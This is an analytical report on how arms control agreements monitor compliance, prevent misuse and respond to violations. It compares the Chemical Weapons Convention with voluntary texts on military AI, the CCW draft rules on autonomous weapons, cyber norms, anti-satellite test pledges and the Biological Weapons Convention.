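# Monitoring compliance, preventing misuse and responding to violations in arms control for emerging technologies

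## What arms control commitments need in order to be kept

Arms control is an agreement between states to limit the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. The best-known agreements cover weapons that have few buyers outside the armed forces, such as nuclear missiles, landmines and shells filled with nerve agent. Governments now want to extend arms control to artificial intelligence, cyber operations, outer space and the life sciences, where the same software or laboratory can serve both a hospital and an army. Specialists call such technology "dual-use" because it has both civilian and military uses.

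States have adopted many declarations and principles on emerging technologies. Most of them assign no one to check compliance, do little to keep civilian technology out of prohibited military use, and include no procedure for responding to violations. Older treaties can help show whether these gaps are unusual or normal in arms control, so this section begins with them.

### Basic terms

Arms control can limit a weapon at several stages. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes between agreements that prevent the underlying technology from spreading (such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), bans on developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon, limits on numbers, and rules about use in war.

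Disarmament is the reduction or elimination of a class of weapons. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, treats it as one possible part of arms control, alongside measures that only make conflict more predictable or protect civilians from it. A state can therefore honour an arms control agreement for decades without giving up any weapons.

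Commitments also differ in legal force. A treaty binds its parties, while a voluntary norm sets out expected conduct that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. CNAS counts even tacit restraint, where rivals hold back without saying so, as arms control. It judges an agreement's success by whether it restrains what states do, whatever its legal form.

Monitoring means collecting information about whether parties do what they promised. Verification adds an agreed way to judge from that information whether a party complies. Photographing a missile base by satellite is monitoring, while verification happens when a treaty body reviews inspectors' reports from the base and reaches a finding. Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of an exercise or an exchange of data on forces, lower suspicion without proving compliance. For example, a government that publishes its policy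 on military AI may reassure its neighbours a little, even though no one has verified that it follows the policy.

### Four parts of a commitment

A commitment that can survive a hard test usually has four parts:

- a rule, which sets out what states may and may not do;
- monitoring, which tells the parties whether the others are keeping to the rule;
- prevention of misuse, meaning the licences, export controls and criminal laws that stop people from turning permitted technology to a prohibited purpose;
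- a response to violations, meaning what other parties or an institution do once they suspect or establish a breach.

Each can fail while the others hold. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities from the air. According to CNAS, the problem was the rule itself, because the limits were hard to obey when using submarines and aircraft in practice, and restraint collapsed once the war was under way. Simple rules that draw an obvious line, such as "no gas" or the ban on permanently blinding lasers, have lasted better.

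States resist monitoring even when they want the agreement, because the openness that would reassure a rival may also show that rival where their own forces are weak. They do not always need a formal monitoring system, since national intelligence services may see enough when a weapon is hard to hide. Inspectors may be needed for weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical and nuclear weapons.

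An agreement with no enforcement clause can still be enforced by the threat of retaliation. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it. No treaty body was involved. CNAS argues that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war far more than international disapproval does. This fear is a weaker restraint when the victim cannot see the violation or cannot trace it to anyone.

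### A complete system: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has all four parts. It dates from 1993, entered into force in 1997 and had 193 parties in December 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, oversees it. In its yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) ranks the convention among the most successful disarmament treaties. By 2023 the OPCW had completed the disarmament of every declared stockpile.

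The rule rests on what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, which bans any use of a technology for a prohibited purpose instead of relying on a list of banned items. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research into protection, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this form. Waterworks worldwide depend on it and it is on none of the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but a barrel of it dropped on soldiers is a chemical weapon. Similarly, police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The drawback is that the rule depends on intention, while inspectors can examine only substances, equipment and records.

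Commitments also need declarations that can be checked. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), a staff note that tracks the filings, quotes the requirement in Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention that each party "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, sorted roughly by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents and other substances with almost none, Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and Schedule 2 lies between them. Separate rules cover other chemical plants. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared sites and compare what they find with what the state reported.

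Governments do much of the work of prevention at home. Each party must make the prohibited acts crimes under its own law. In the UK, for example, ministers report to Parliament each year on the country's declarations, the inspections it received, and its licensing and trade controls, as in the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

Routine inspections can miss a hidden weapons plant because the state hiding it will not declare it. Under Article IX of the Convention, a party that suspects a violation can ask the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, to obtain clarification from another party, which has ten days to answer. Whether or not it has sought clarification first, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons,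 but it has no right to refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the Council, within twelve hours, can stop it. A separate procedure covers investigations of alleged use.

States use the clarification step. SIPRI records that several of them asked Russia for clarification in 2025 after OPCW visits confirmed the presence of a riot control agent at battlefield sites in Ukraine, and that the procedure was also used over Sudan. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) documents a further exchange in which France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom filed a joint request on 5 March 2026, Russia replied on 13 March, and France wrote to the Council again on 4 May.

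OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that, as of July 2025, no party had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since the Convention entered into force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) had good reason to call a request for a challenge inspection uncharted territory. States have instead asked for ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has sent to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, among others, over the past decade.

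Inspectors still train for challenge inspections, and thirteen of them practised scenarios with live agents in Slovakia in May 2025. The parties have been less diligent. At the end of that month, 51 had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no record of which radio frequencies the teams could use. The power to request an inspection may still deter cheating, because a cheat cannot be sure that nobody will use it, but almost three decades without a request must have made cheating look less risky.

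Sudan is the current test. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who interviewed eight witnesses and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals in 2024 and 2025. They could not identify the substance and did not conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons. *The Washington Post* obtained documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. The experts it consulted thought the material credible but said a firm answer would require access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence. Sudan's authorities deny using such weapons. Challenge inspections are meant to provide access to suspect sites, but the steps under way in late November 2026 were milder. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Russian state-media report, some parties had asked for clarification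 under Article IX and the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help in looking into the reports.

If a party fails to correct a breach, the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members, can restrict or suspend that party's rights and recommend collective measures to the other members. In especially grave cases, it can take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 because Syria had used chemical weapons. Syria regained them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

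Monitoring costs money, and it can lapse for lack of funds even if no state leaves the treaty or produces banned weapons. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned that a halt in American funding put the work of finding and destroying chemical weapons at risk.

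### How common oversight is

Few agreements come with machinery like this. Wilfred Wan and a small team at Uppsala University in Sweden tried to put a number on it, using a database of 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sort the agreements into four levels of oversight:

- verified compliance, where an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency has access rights and can confirm what states report;
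- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks;
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them;
- no oversight at all.

The bottom level has the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s.

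One of those two was New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for data exchanges, notifications and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, which removed the last legal limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. SIPRI estimates that these hold almost 86% of the world's warheads. SIPRI also finds that nuclear-armed states have become more secretive in recent years, partly because of the decay of agreements that had obliged them to share information.

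The Uppsala figures should be treated with some caution because they come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and count a treaty with 193 parties the same as a minor bilateral accord. A heading in the study gives 40% as the share of all regulated "weapons" that have no oversight, but the text beneath it refers to agreements, which is what the team counted. The team also applied its definition of the top category loosely. It included New START, under which American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases and no independent body took part.

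The count by decade covers new agreements, not those in force. The world needed only one Chemical Weapons Convention, and some of the drop after the 1990s may mean that negotiators had already dealt with the more tractable subjects. Countries may also have monitored compliance with agreements that have no verification clause. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, by which Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, provided for no inspectors, but warships on a lake are easy to see, and the agreement is still in force.

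Wan and colleagues argue that verification depends on "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". They say states worried about autonomous weapons should create such a moment by building a coalition outside the consensus forums, as the sponsors of the cluster munitions ban did. A tally of treaties cannot establish that verification depends on trust. The Soviet Union and the United States concluded several arms control treaties while deeply hostile to each other, and the study ends by tracing the most durable inspection regimes to adversaries who feared undetected cheating. Inspection may have produced trust as much as it depended on it. The evidence more safely supports a narrower conclusion, that arms control often lacks oversight and that this problem predates AI.

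### Where states negotiate

Talks on the newer technologies are spread over several forums with different rules. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and international security. Every UN member has a vote there, and a majority can send a resolution to the full Assembly, but these resolutions are not binding. In 2025 the Assembly opened its own discussions on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

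The older venue for that subject is Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet. They can adopt binding protocols, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Their expert group on autonomous weapons has a three-year mandate that ends in 2026, and SIPRI notes that the parties must then decide whether formal negotiations on an instrument can start.

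The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. They cover autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. Governments that endorse the summits' texts take on no legal obligation.

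## What current commitments on new technologies say about compliance

International commitments on new military technology mostly leave each state to check its own conduct. This is true of the recent declarations on AI and cyber operations, and largely true of the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty in force since 1975. The table shows who checks compliance with each of seven instruments, what stops misuse, and what follows a breach.

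| Instrument | Legal force | Who checks compliance | What stops misuse | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future, Action 27 (2024) | Voluntary | Nobody | Further talks on the risks | Nothing |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Each state's own officials, with some public information | Internal safeguards against failures | Nothing between states |
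| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | Voluntary | Each state, through its own audit trails and legal reviews | Protection of data against tampering | Investigation by the state itself |
| CCW elements on autonomous weapons (September 2026) | Voluntary | Each state, through its own legal reviews | No clause on stockpiling or transfer | The state's own accountability procedures |
| UN cyber norms (2015) | Voluntary | Nobody | States should not knowingly let attackers use their territory, and should try to curb the spread of malicious tools | Help for the victim on request |
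| Anti-satellite test pledges (from 2022) | Voluntary, by national pledge | Nobody assigned, though other states can track debris | Nothing, since states keep the missiles | Nothing |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Binding | Nobody, though parties exchange information each year | Ban on every hostile purpose, backed by national laws | Consultation, then a complaint to the UN Security Council |

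Much of the table lists measures that a state applies to itself. Its lawyers review a weapon, its engineers test it, and its officers investigate if something goes wrong. In an external check, someone outside the government sees evidence and forms a view, as an OPCW inspector does at a chemical plant. The two are easy to confuse because diplomats use words like "oversight" and "accountability" for both.

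Measures that states apply to themselves can do a lot of good. An army that tests a targeting system properly may find faults that no foreign inspector would notice. But a rival learns little from the test, because the state that ran it decides whether anyone else sees the results.

### The UN pact and the declarations on military AI

The Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, is the most widely backed of the AI texts and the least detailed. In Action 27, states promise to advance talks on preventing an arms race in outer space and to urgently pursue the CCW expert group's discussions on autonomous weapons. They also promise to help poorer countries use digital technology safely and to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI. The UN Secretary-General is to keep reporting on developments in science and technology, but those reports do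 not examine what any particular government does with the technology. Since states have mainly promised to talk and to assess, it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more practical. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing states agree that they should take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within the law, and that senior officials should oversee its high-consequence uses, including weapons. They should train their staff, define what each system is for, and test it throughout its life. Operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

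The measure on documentation calls for data sources, design procedures and records to be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence personnel. The commitments involving other states and the public are looser. Endorsers promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, keep discussing responsible military use of AI among themselves, support other efforts on the subject and promote the measures to the rest of the world. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and the declaration names no body to collect or compare what governments publish. It also has no procedure for dealing with a state that endorses the measures and ignores them.

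The declaration's current standing is modest. Endorsing states held a first plenary meeting in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. That September, the REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action, the outcome of the Seoul summit, listed the declaration among parallel initiatives. The Pathways to Action, which REAIM produced in A Coruña in 2026, does not mention it, but the newer list covers only developments since Seoul, so the omission is by itself weak evidence of the declaration's standing.

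The Pathways to Action gives the most detail on what should happen inside a defence ministry. Its endorsers invite states and others to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (paragraph 16), protect data from tampering, including by terrorist groups (17), and name a focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer (21). Under paragraph 18, states and others should also keep audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life and have mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them.

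If a targeting tool marked an ambulance as a military vehicle, an audit trail could show which version of the software was running, what the sensors recorded and what the operator saw on the screen. Paragraph 18 doesn't specify who may read that record, so a ministry could comply fully and still keep it to itself. Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command. Under it, states should also "consider" measures that make it easier to hold people to account, such as digital forensics and clear processes for investigations, but the state whose system failed would still be the one investigating.

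Other states have no role until paragraph 23, which covers confidence-building measures. Governments could share information on their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The closest measure to an outside check is visits to facilities. States would take all these steps "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and would explore opportunities for visits "where feasible and consistent with national security". Such visits may help officers from different countries get to know one another, but the host would not have to show anything it wanted to keep hidden.

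The 2026 Pathways text says less about misuse than the earlier Blueprint, endorsed in Seoul. The Seoul endorsers stressed the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted "robust control and security measures" to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pathways text repeats none of these points. It builds on the Blueprint and does not replace it, so a state that endorsed both has taken on both sets of commitments. But although the endorsers described the 2026 text as a step towards putting the earlier principles into practice, it contains no practical measure for controlling who obtains the technology.

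The summit also only partly took up the work of the REAIM Global Commission, an expert body that grew out of the first summit and published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. In paragraph 4 of the Pathways, the endorsers "take note" of the Commission's recommendations, diplomatic wording that commits nobody to carry them out. They single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, on governance that varies with risk, and on "robust oversight and accountability mechanisms". The Pathways include responsibility by design as a separate recommendation and draw on the risk-based approach in the paragraphs on risk assessment and testing. They provide for oversight only within the state, through audit trails, chains of command and a coordinating official, and contain no mechanism for one government to answer to others.

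### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) had the more ambitious task of working on "elements of an instrument" from 2024 to 2026. These were building blocks for a possible agreement whose legal form the parties would settle later. Like the CCW itself, the group decided by consensus.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, had no inspectors, no declarations to an outside body and no complaints procedure. States were to do the following themselves:

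- review new weapons, and significant changes to existing ones, against international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war;
- test the systems, including in realistic simulations;
- refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully;
- prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction;
- maintain internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to act on them.

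The draft encouraged governments to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. This was weak even by the standards of the CCW, whose 1996 protocol on mines requires parties to report annually on how they carry it out, provide for penal sanctions against people who commit serious violations, and consult one another when problems arise. Like the draft, the protocol has no inspectors, but each party receives written reports from the others.

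UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two drafts of the group's final report, circulated on 7 July and 3 September 2026. The group dropped several of the compliance provisions in its last week, between 31 August and the early hours of 5 September. Readers can follow the argument in the UN's automatic transcripts, such as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). These are not official records and the software garbles some words, but the positions are clear enough.

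On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, announced that he had removed the clause on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems. The clause was the closest that the draft came to limiting possession. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it made an exception for limited protective purposes. States could keep the minimum quantity of forbidden systems needed for training and developing countermeasures, and had to destroy them afterwards. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said that they regretted the deletion. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Ireland accepted the deletion on the understanding that negotiators could bring the clause back later.

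The clause would have been difficult to apply because each state would have decided for itself whether its own weapon could be used lawfully, and few would have said it could not. Ukraine had also reasonably asked, according to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, whether the clause was meant to match the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction or to create some other standard, whose limits the group would then have to work out.

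Even so, the deletion left a gap on misuse, because no other clause in the December draft dealt with who obtains these weapons. Armenia would have liked the revised text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous systems. India proposed a line on preventing their "diversion, theft or illicit acquisition", which the chair asked delegations to consider. In its 2019 guiding principles, the group had already advised states to consider the risk that terrorists will acquire such weapons, but it did not specify what states should do about that risk.

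The July draft included a clause that the December draft lacked. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the clause required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The British delegate explained that people who work on AI use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Traceability matters after an incident because a crater and fragments may show what a weapon hit but not why its software chose that target.

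The United States wanted to delete the clause, though it was willing to keep working on the ideas. Israel supported deletion, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to humanitarian law. Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. The chair had by then dropped "explainable" in search of a compromise. Pakistan replied that it could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability, and Switzerland asked how states could comply with the law if they could not predict what their weapons would do.

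The adopted report dropped all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The critics had a point about precision, since even the United Kingdom, which was sympathetic to explainability, agreed that the terms had no distinct legal meaning. But several delegations had offered to soften them with a word such as "adequately", which would have dealt with Türkiye's objection. The chair later said that the report still requires states to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. That requirement is useful before an attack, but it does not oblige anyone to keep the records that an investigator would need afterwards. Traceability and explainability remain in the REAIM text, perhaps because governments accept stronger language more readily when it is not being considered for a treaty.

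The chair's version of 3 September also cut back the clause on investigations. Under the December text, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents and for taking appropriate action. The chair removed investigation, reporting and action, and kept what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer made sense, because it required mechanisms without stating what they were for. She suggested that they be for "addressing" incidents.

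Delegations then argued over the verb. Russia wanted "are encouraged to" in place of "must". The United States proposed "need to", because it reserved "must" for existing legal duties and did not think this was one. Panama preferred to keep "must". The chair tried the American wording but moved on when Russia objected.

The quarrel over verbs reflected a disagreement about the law. Ukraine had argued on 2 September that the duties to suppress and investigate violations are already customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign anything, and are not purely an internal matter. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and bring them to court. The draft clause went further, because it would have applied to any incident that *may* involve a violation, before anyone had identified a crime or a suspect. On that reading the American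 position is defensible, but suspects will seldom be identified if nobody is obliged to investigate such incidents.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it applies only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts had covered all international law. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Russia had called the paragraph on design redundant. Brazil had replied that design is the most critical phase, because decisions made then determine whether a weapon can comply with the rules later.

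When the group presented its report the following week, France named several subjects that were still missing. According to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, these included legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical features of testing, and the practical side of accountability. Reviews of modified systems matter more for AI than for most weapons because a software update can change overnight how a drone picks its targets, while an artillery shell stays much as it was when lawyers approved it.

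Some states also tried to limit how the surviving text could be interpreted. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said on the record at a United Nations session that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" binds a state only where it is already bound. It added that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This interpretation does not bind other states, but it means Türkiye has declined in advance to share code and data that an outsider might well request to verify how an autonomous weapon behaves.

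Supporters of stricter rules concentrated on what the rules should cover. The ICRC proposed two additions to the July draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither would help one state find out whether another was complying. The proposals for contact between states were modest. After the adoption, India proposed that a future group should let governments discuss how they carry out the elements at home, and the United States favoured voluntary exchanges of practice to build confidence. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the review conference in November 2026 did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

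### Cyberspace and outer space

Governments have had longer to add oversight to their rules for cyberspace but have not done so. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly then endorsed. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) calls them the framework "ostensibly governing state behaviour".

Under some of the norms, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure on which the public depends, such as power grids. They should also not attack the emergency response teams that deal with cyber incidents, or use their own teams to attack others. Other norms cover what states should do at home, such as protecting their infrastructure, respecting human rights online and encouraging people to report software flaws responsibly.

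The norms deal with misuse more directly than most of the AI texts. A state should not knowingly allow its territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, whether by criminal gangs or its own agencies. States should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions, and take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain so that buyers can trust what they install. These norms depend on words such as "knowingly" and "reasonable". A government that chooses not to investigate hackers on its territory can say it did not know what they were doing, and the norms create no body to dispute that claim.

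They do include some basic guidance on responding to incidents. A state whose infrastructure is under attack can ask another for help, and the other should respond to appropriate requests. Before blaming anyone, states should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. This is sensible advice, but the victim must still gather the evidence, name the attacker and decide what to do, and no institution exists to confirm its finding.

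A UN working group, the OEWG, reviewed this framework between 2021 and 2025. In its final report, the group noted rising concern over malicious uses of digital technology (UN OEWG, 2025). According to ICT4Peace, the group did not extend the norms. IISD reports that its main product was a permanent successor called the Global Mechanism, which members agreed on by consensus.

The Global Mechanism gives states a regular place to talk. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes it as a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that reports to the First Committee, with a plenary session every year, two thematic groups (one on helping states build their capacity) and a review conference every five years. UNODA scheduled the first substantive plenary for July 2026 and the thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. A government can raise a cyberattack at these meetings and the accused government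 can deny it, but none of the meetings has the job of receiving a complaint, establishing the facts or deciding whether a state broke a norm.

The pledges on anti-satellite tests are much narrower. In April 2022 the United States committed not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired at satellites from the Earth's surface or from an aircraft. Other governments then made similar pledges, and in December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to do the same. The concern was debris like that created in November 2021, when Russia destroyed one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 trackable fragments.

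The pledge has no monitoring clause, but it has less need of one than the AI texts do. A destructive test scatters wreckage that other states can track with radar and telescopes, so a violation would be difficult to hide. Violations would be this clear because the pledge covers so little. A state may still keep its missiles, build more, test them without hitting anything, and work on lasers or on satellites that attack other satellites. Other states would probably know of a violation within hours, but they have not agreed on how to respond.

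### The Biological Weapons Convention

A binding ban can have some of the same gaps as the voluntary texts discussed so far, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. It opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This general purpose criterion, which the Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted, covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972.

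The provisions on misuse are also reasonably strong. Parties may not transfer such agents to anyone or help anyone make them (Article III), and each must take measures to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory (Article IV). But the convention provides no way to find out whether governments comply. It has no inspectors, and its text does not require parties to declare their laboratories. In the 1980s the parties agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but for decades fewer than half of them did so, and nobody verified what they sent.

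Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that suspects a breach can consult the accused state. Under Article VI, it can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself or an ally. The Secretary-General can separately investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but this power does not cover suspicious laboratories.

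The parties tried to fill this gap in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had run a huge secret weapons programme after joining the convention, and Iraq's programme had come to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Government experts first examined possible verification measures, and from 1995 a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, worked on a protocol to add them. By spring 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

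The draft protocol would have given the convention much of the system of compliance measures that chemical disarmament already had. Parties would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. Officials from a new international organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites. If a declaration raised doubts, other parties could have asked for clarification and, in serious cases, requested an investigation of a suspect facility or an alleged attack.

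In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the approach behind it. The American delegation argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons and a violator could clean a site before visitors arrived. It also feared that visits would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and companies. Supporters of the protocol thought visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, even if they could not guarantee detection. Many supporters were American allies, and they did not go ahead without the United States. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

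Both sides of that argument have held up fairly well. Biological work is hard to verify, for the reasons the Americans gave. But the alternative was no checks at all, and the parties have had none for a quarter of a century. Verification stayed off the formal agenda until the 2022 review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, described this as breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock".

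The working group completed its ninth session on 21 August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the convention's support unit calculated that 93.5% of the draft report was highlighted in green or yellow, with green marking agreed passages. In the part on compliance and verification, almost every sub-paragraph was green. These sub-paragraphs set out what future discussions of verification might cover, so the delegates were close to agreeing on an agenda but still several steps away from laboratory inspections.

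Other parts of the draft would have more immediate effects. The parties are negotiating two new mechanisms, one to review developments in science and technology and one to promote cooperation and assistance. The two have to be balanced because Article X of the convention promises access to biology for peaceful purposes, and many states want that promise kept alongside tighter controls. One group of delegates had to deal with unilateral coercive measures (sanctions and similar restrictions) and left one of its sub-paragraphs unresolved.

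The group has five working days in December 2026 before its mandate runs out. Bencini, on his last working day in Geneva, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events doubts that the review conference due in 2027 could rescue the talks, since many governments would be reluctant to spend another four years on negotiations that might produce nothing. Some delegates have privately raised the idea of moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. They could then work on investigating alleged attacks without settling the dispute over access to technology.

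## The case for voluntary norms and the case for relying on existing law

Many governments and experts would rather not build an international compliance body for military AI now. Supporters of voluntary norms think states need shared terms, working national procedures and some experience comparing them before anyone can check compliance with a rule. Supporters of existing law think humanitarian law already covers AI weapons and that each state should apply it through its own lawyers. Some governments hold parts of both positions.

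### Starting with voluntary norms

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two REAIM summits. Small Wars Journal (2026) also credits them with the later General Assembly resolution, backed by 167 states, that led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) describes the exchanges as the first of their kind under UN auspices and notes that the United States did not attend.

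*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind this approach. Tim Sweijs advises the secretariat of the REAIM Global Commission, so the paper is probably close to the sponsors' thinking. It treats norms as a way for states to make one another's behaviour more predictable in areas that treaties do not yet cover. The paper describes three stages in a norm's development, borrowed from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. First, a few states or campaigners propose a norm and find the wording for it. If enough important states accept it, others see an advantage in joining. Eventually states internalise the norm and follow it routinely.

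Shared terms might have to come before inspections. Suppose states promise to keep "appropriate human judgement" over autonomous weapons. In one army an operator approves every target, while in another a commander chooses an area and a time limit and lets the weapon find targets within them. An inspector with full access to both armies could describe what each one does and still be unable to say which had kept the promise. National procedures matter for inspections too, because an army that keeps no test records has nothing to show an inspector.

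Sweijs and Romansky acknowledge the weaknesses of norms. Some governments endorse them for the sake of their reputation but change nothing. Others interpret a norm so broadly that it permits what they were already doing, or break it and present the breach as compliance. Other states can condemn this behaviour but often have few means of punishing it. They argue that a norm spreads and lasts more easily if it is adoptable, verifiable and enforceable. The norms on military AI mostly meet only the first condition.

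The paper's recommendations therefore go beyond voluntary norms. Without waiting for those norms to mature, Sweijs and Romansky want states to work out the technical and operational details and start building an institutionalised regime that covers everything from production to use in battle.

Another argument for keeping commitments loose is the speed of technological change. *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement by American diplomats on the CCW talks, warns against codifying conclusions that new technology would make obsolete. This is a real risk for a treaty that lists particular devices or fixes a technical threshold, but a much smaller one for a rule about purpose, such as the Biological Weapons Convention's ban, which has needed no amendment in half a century.

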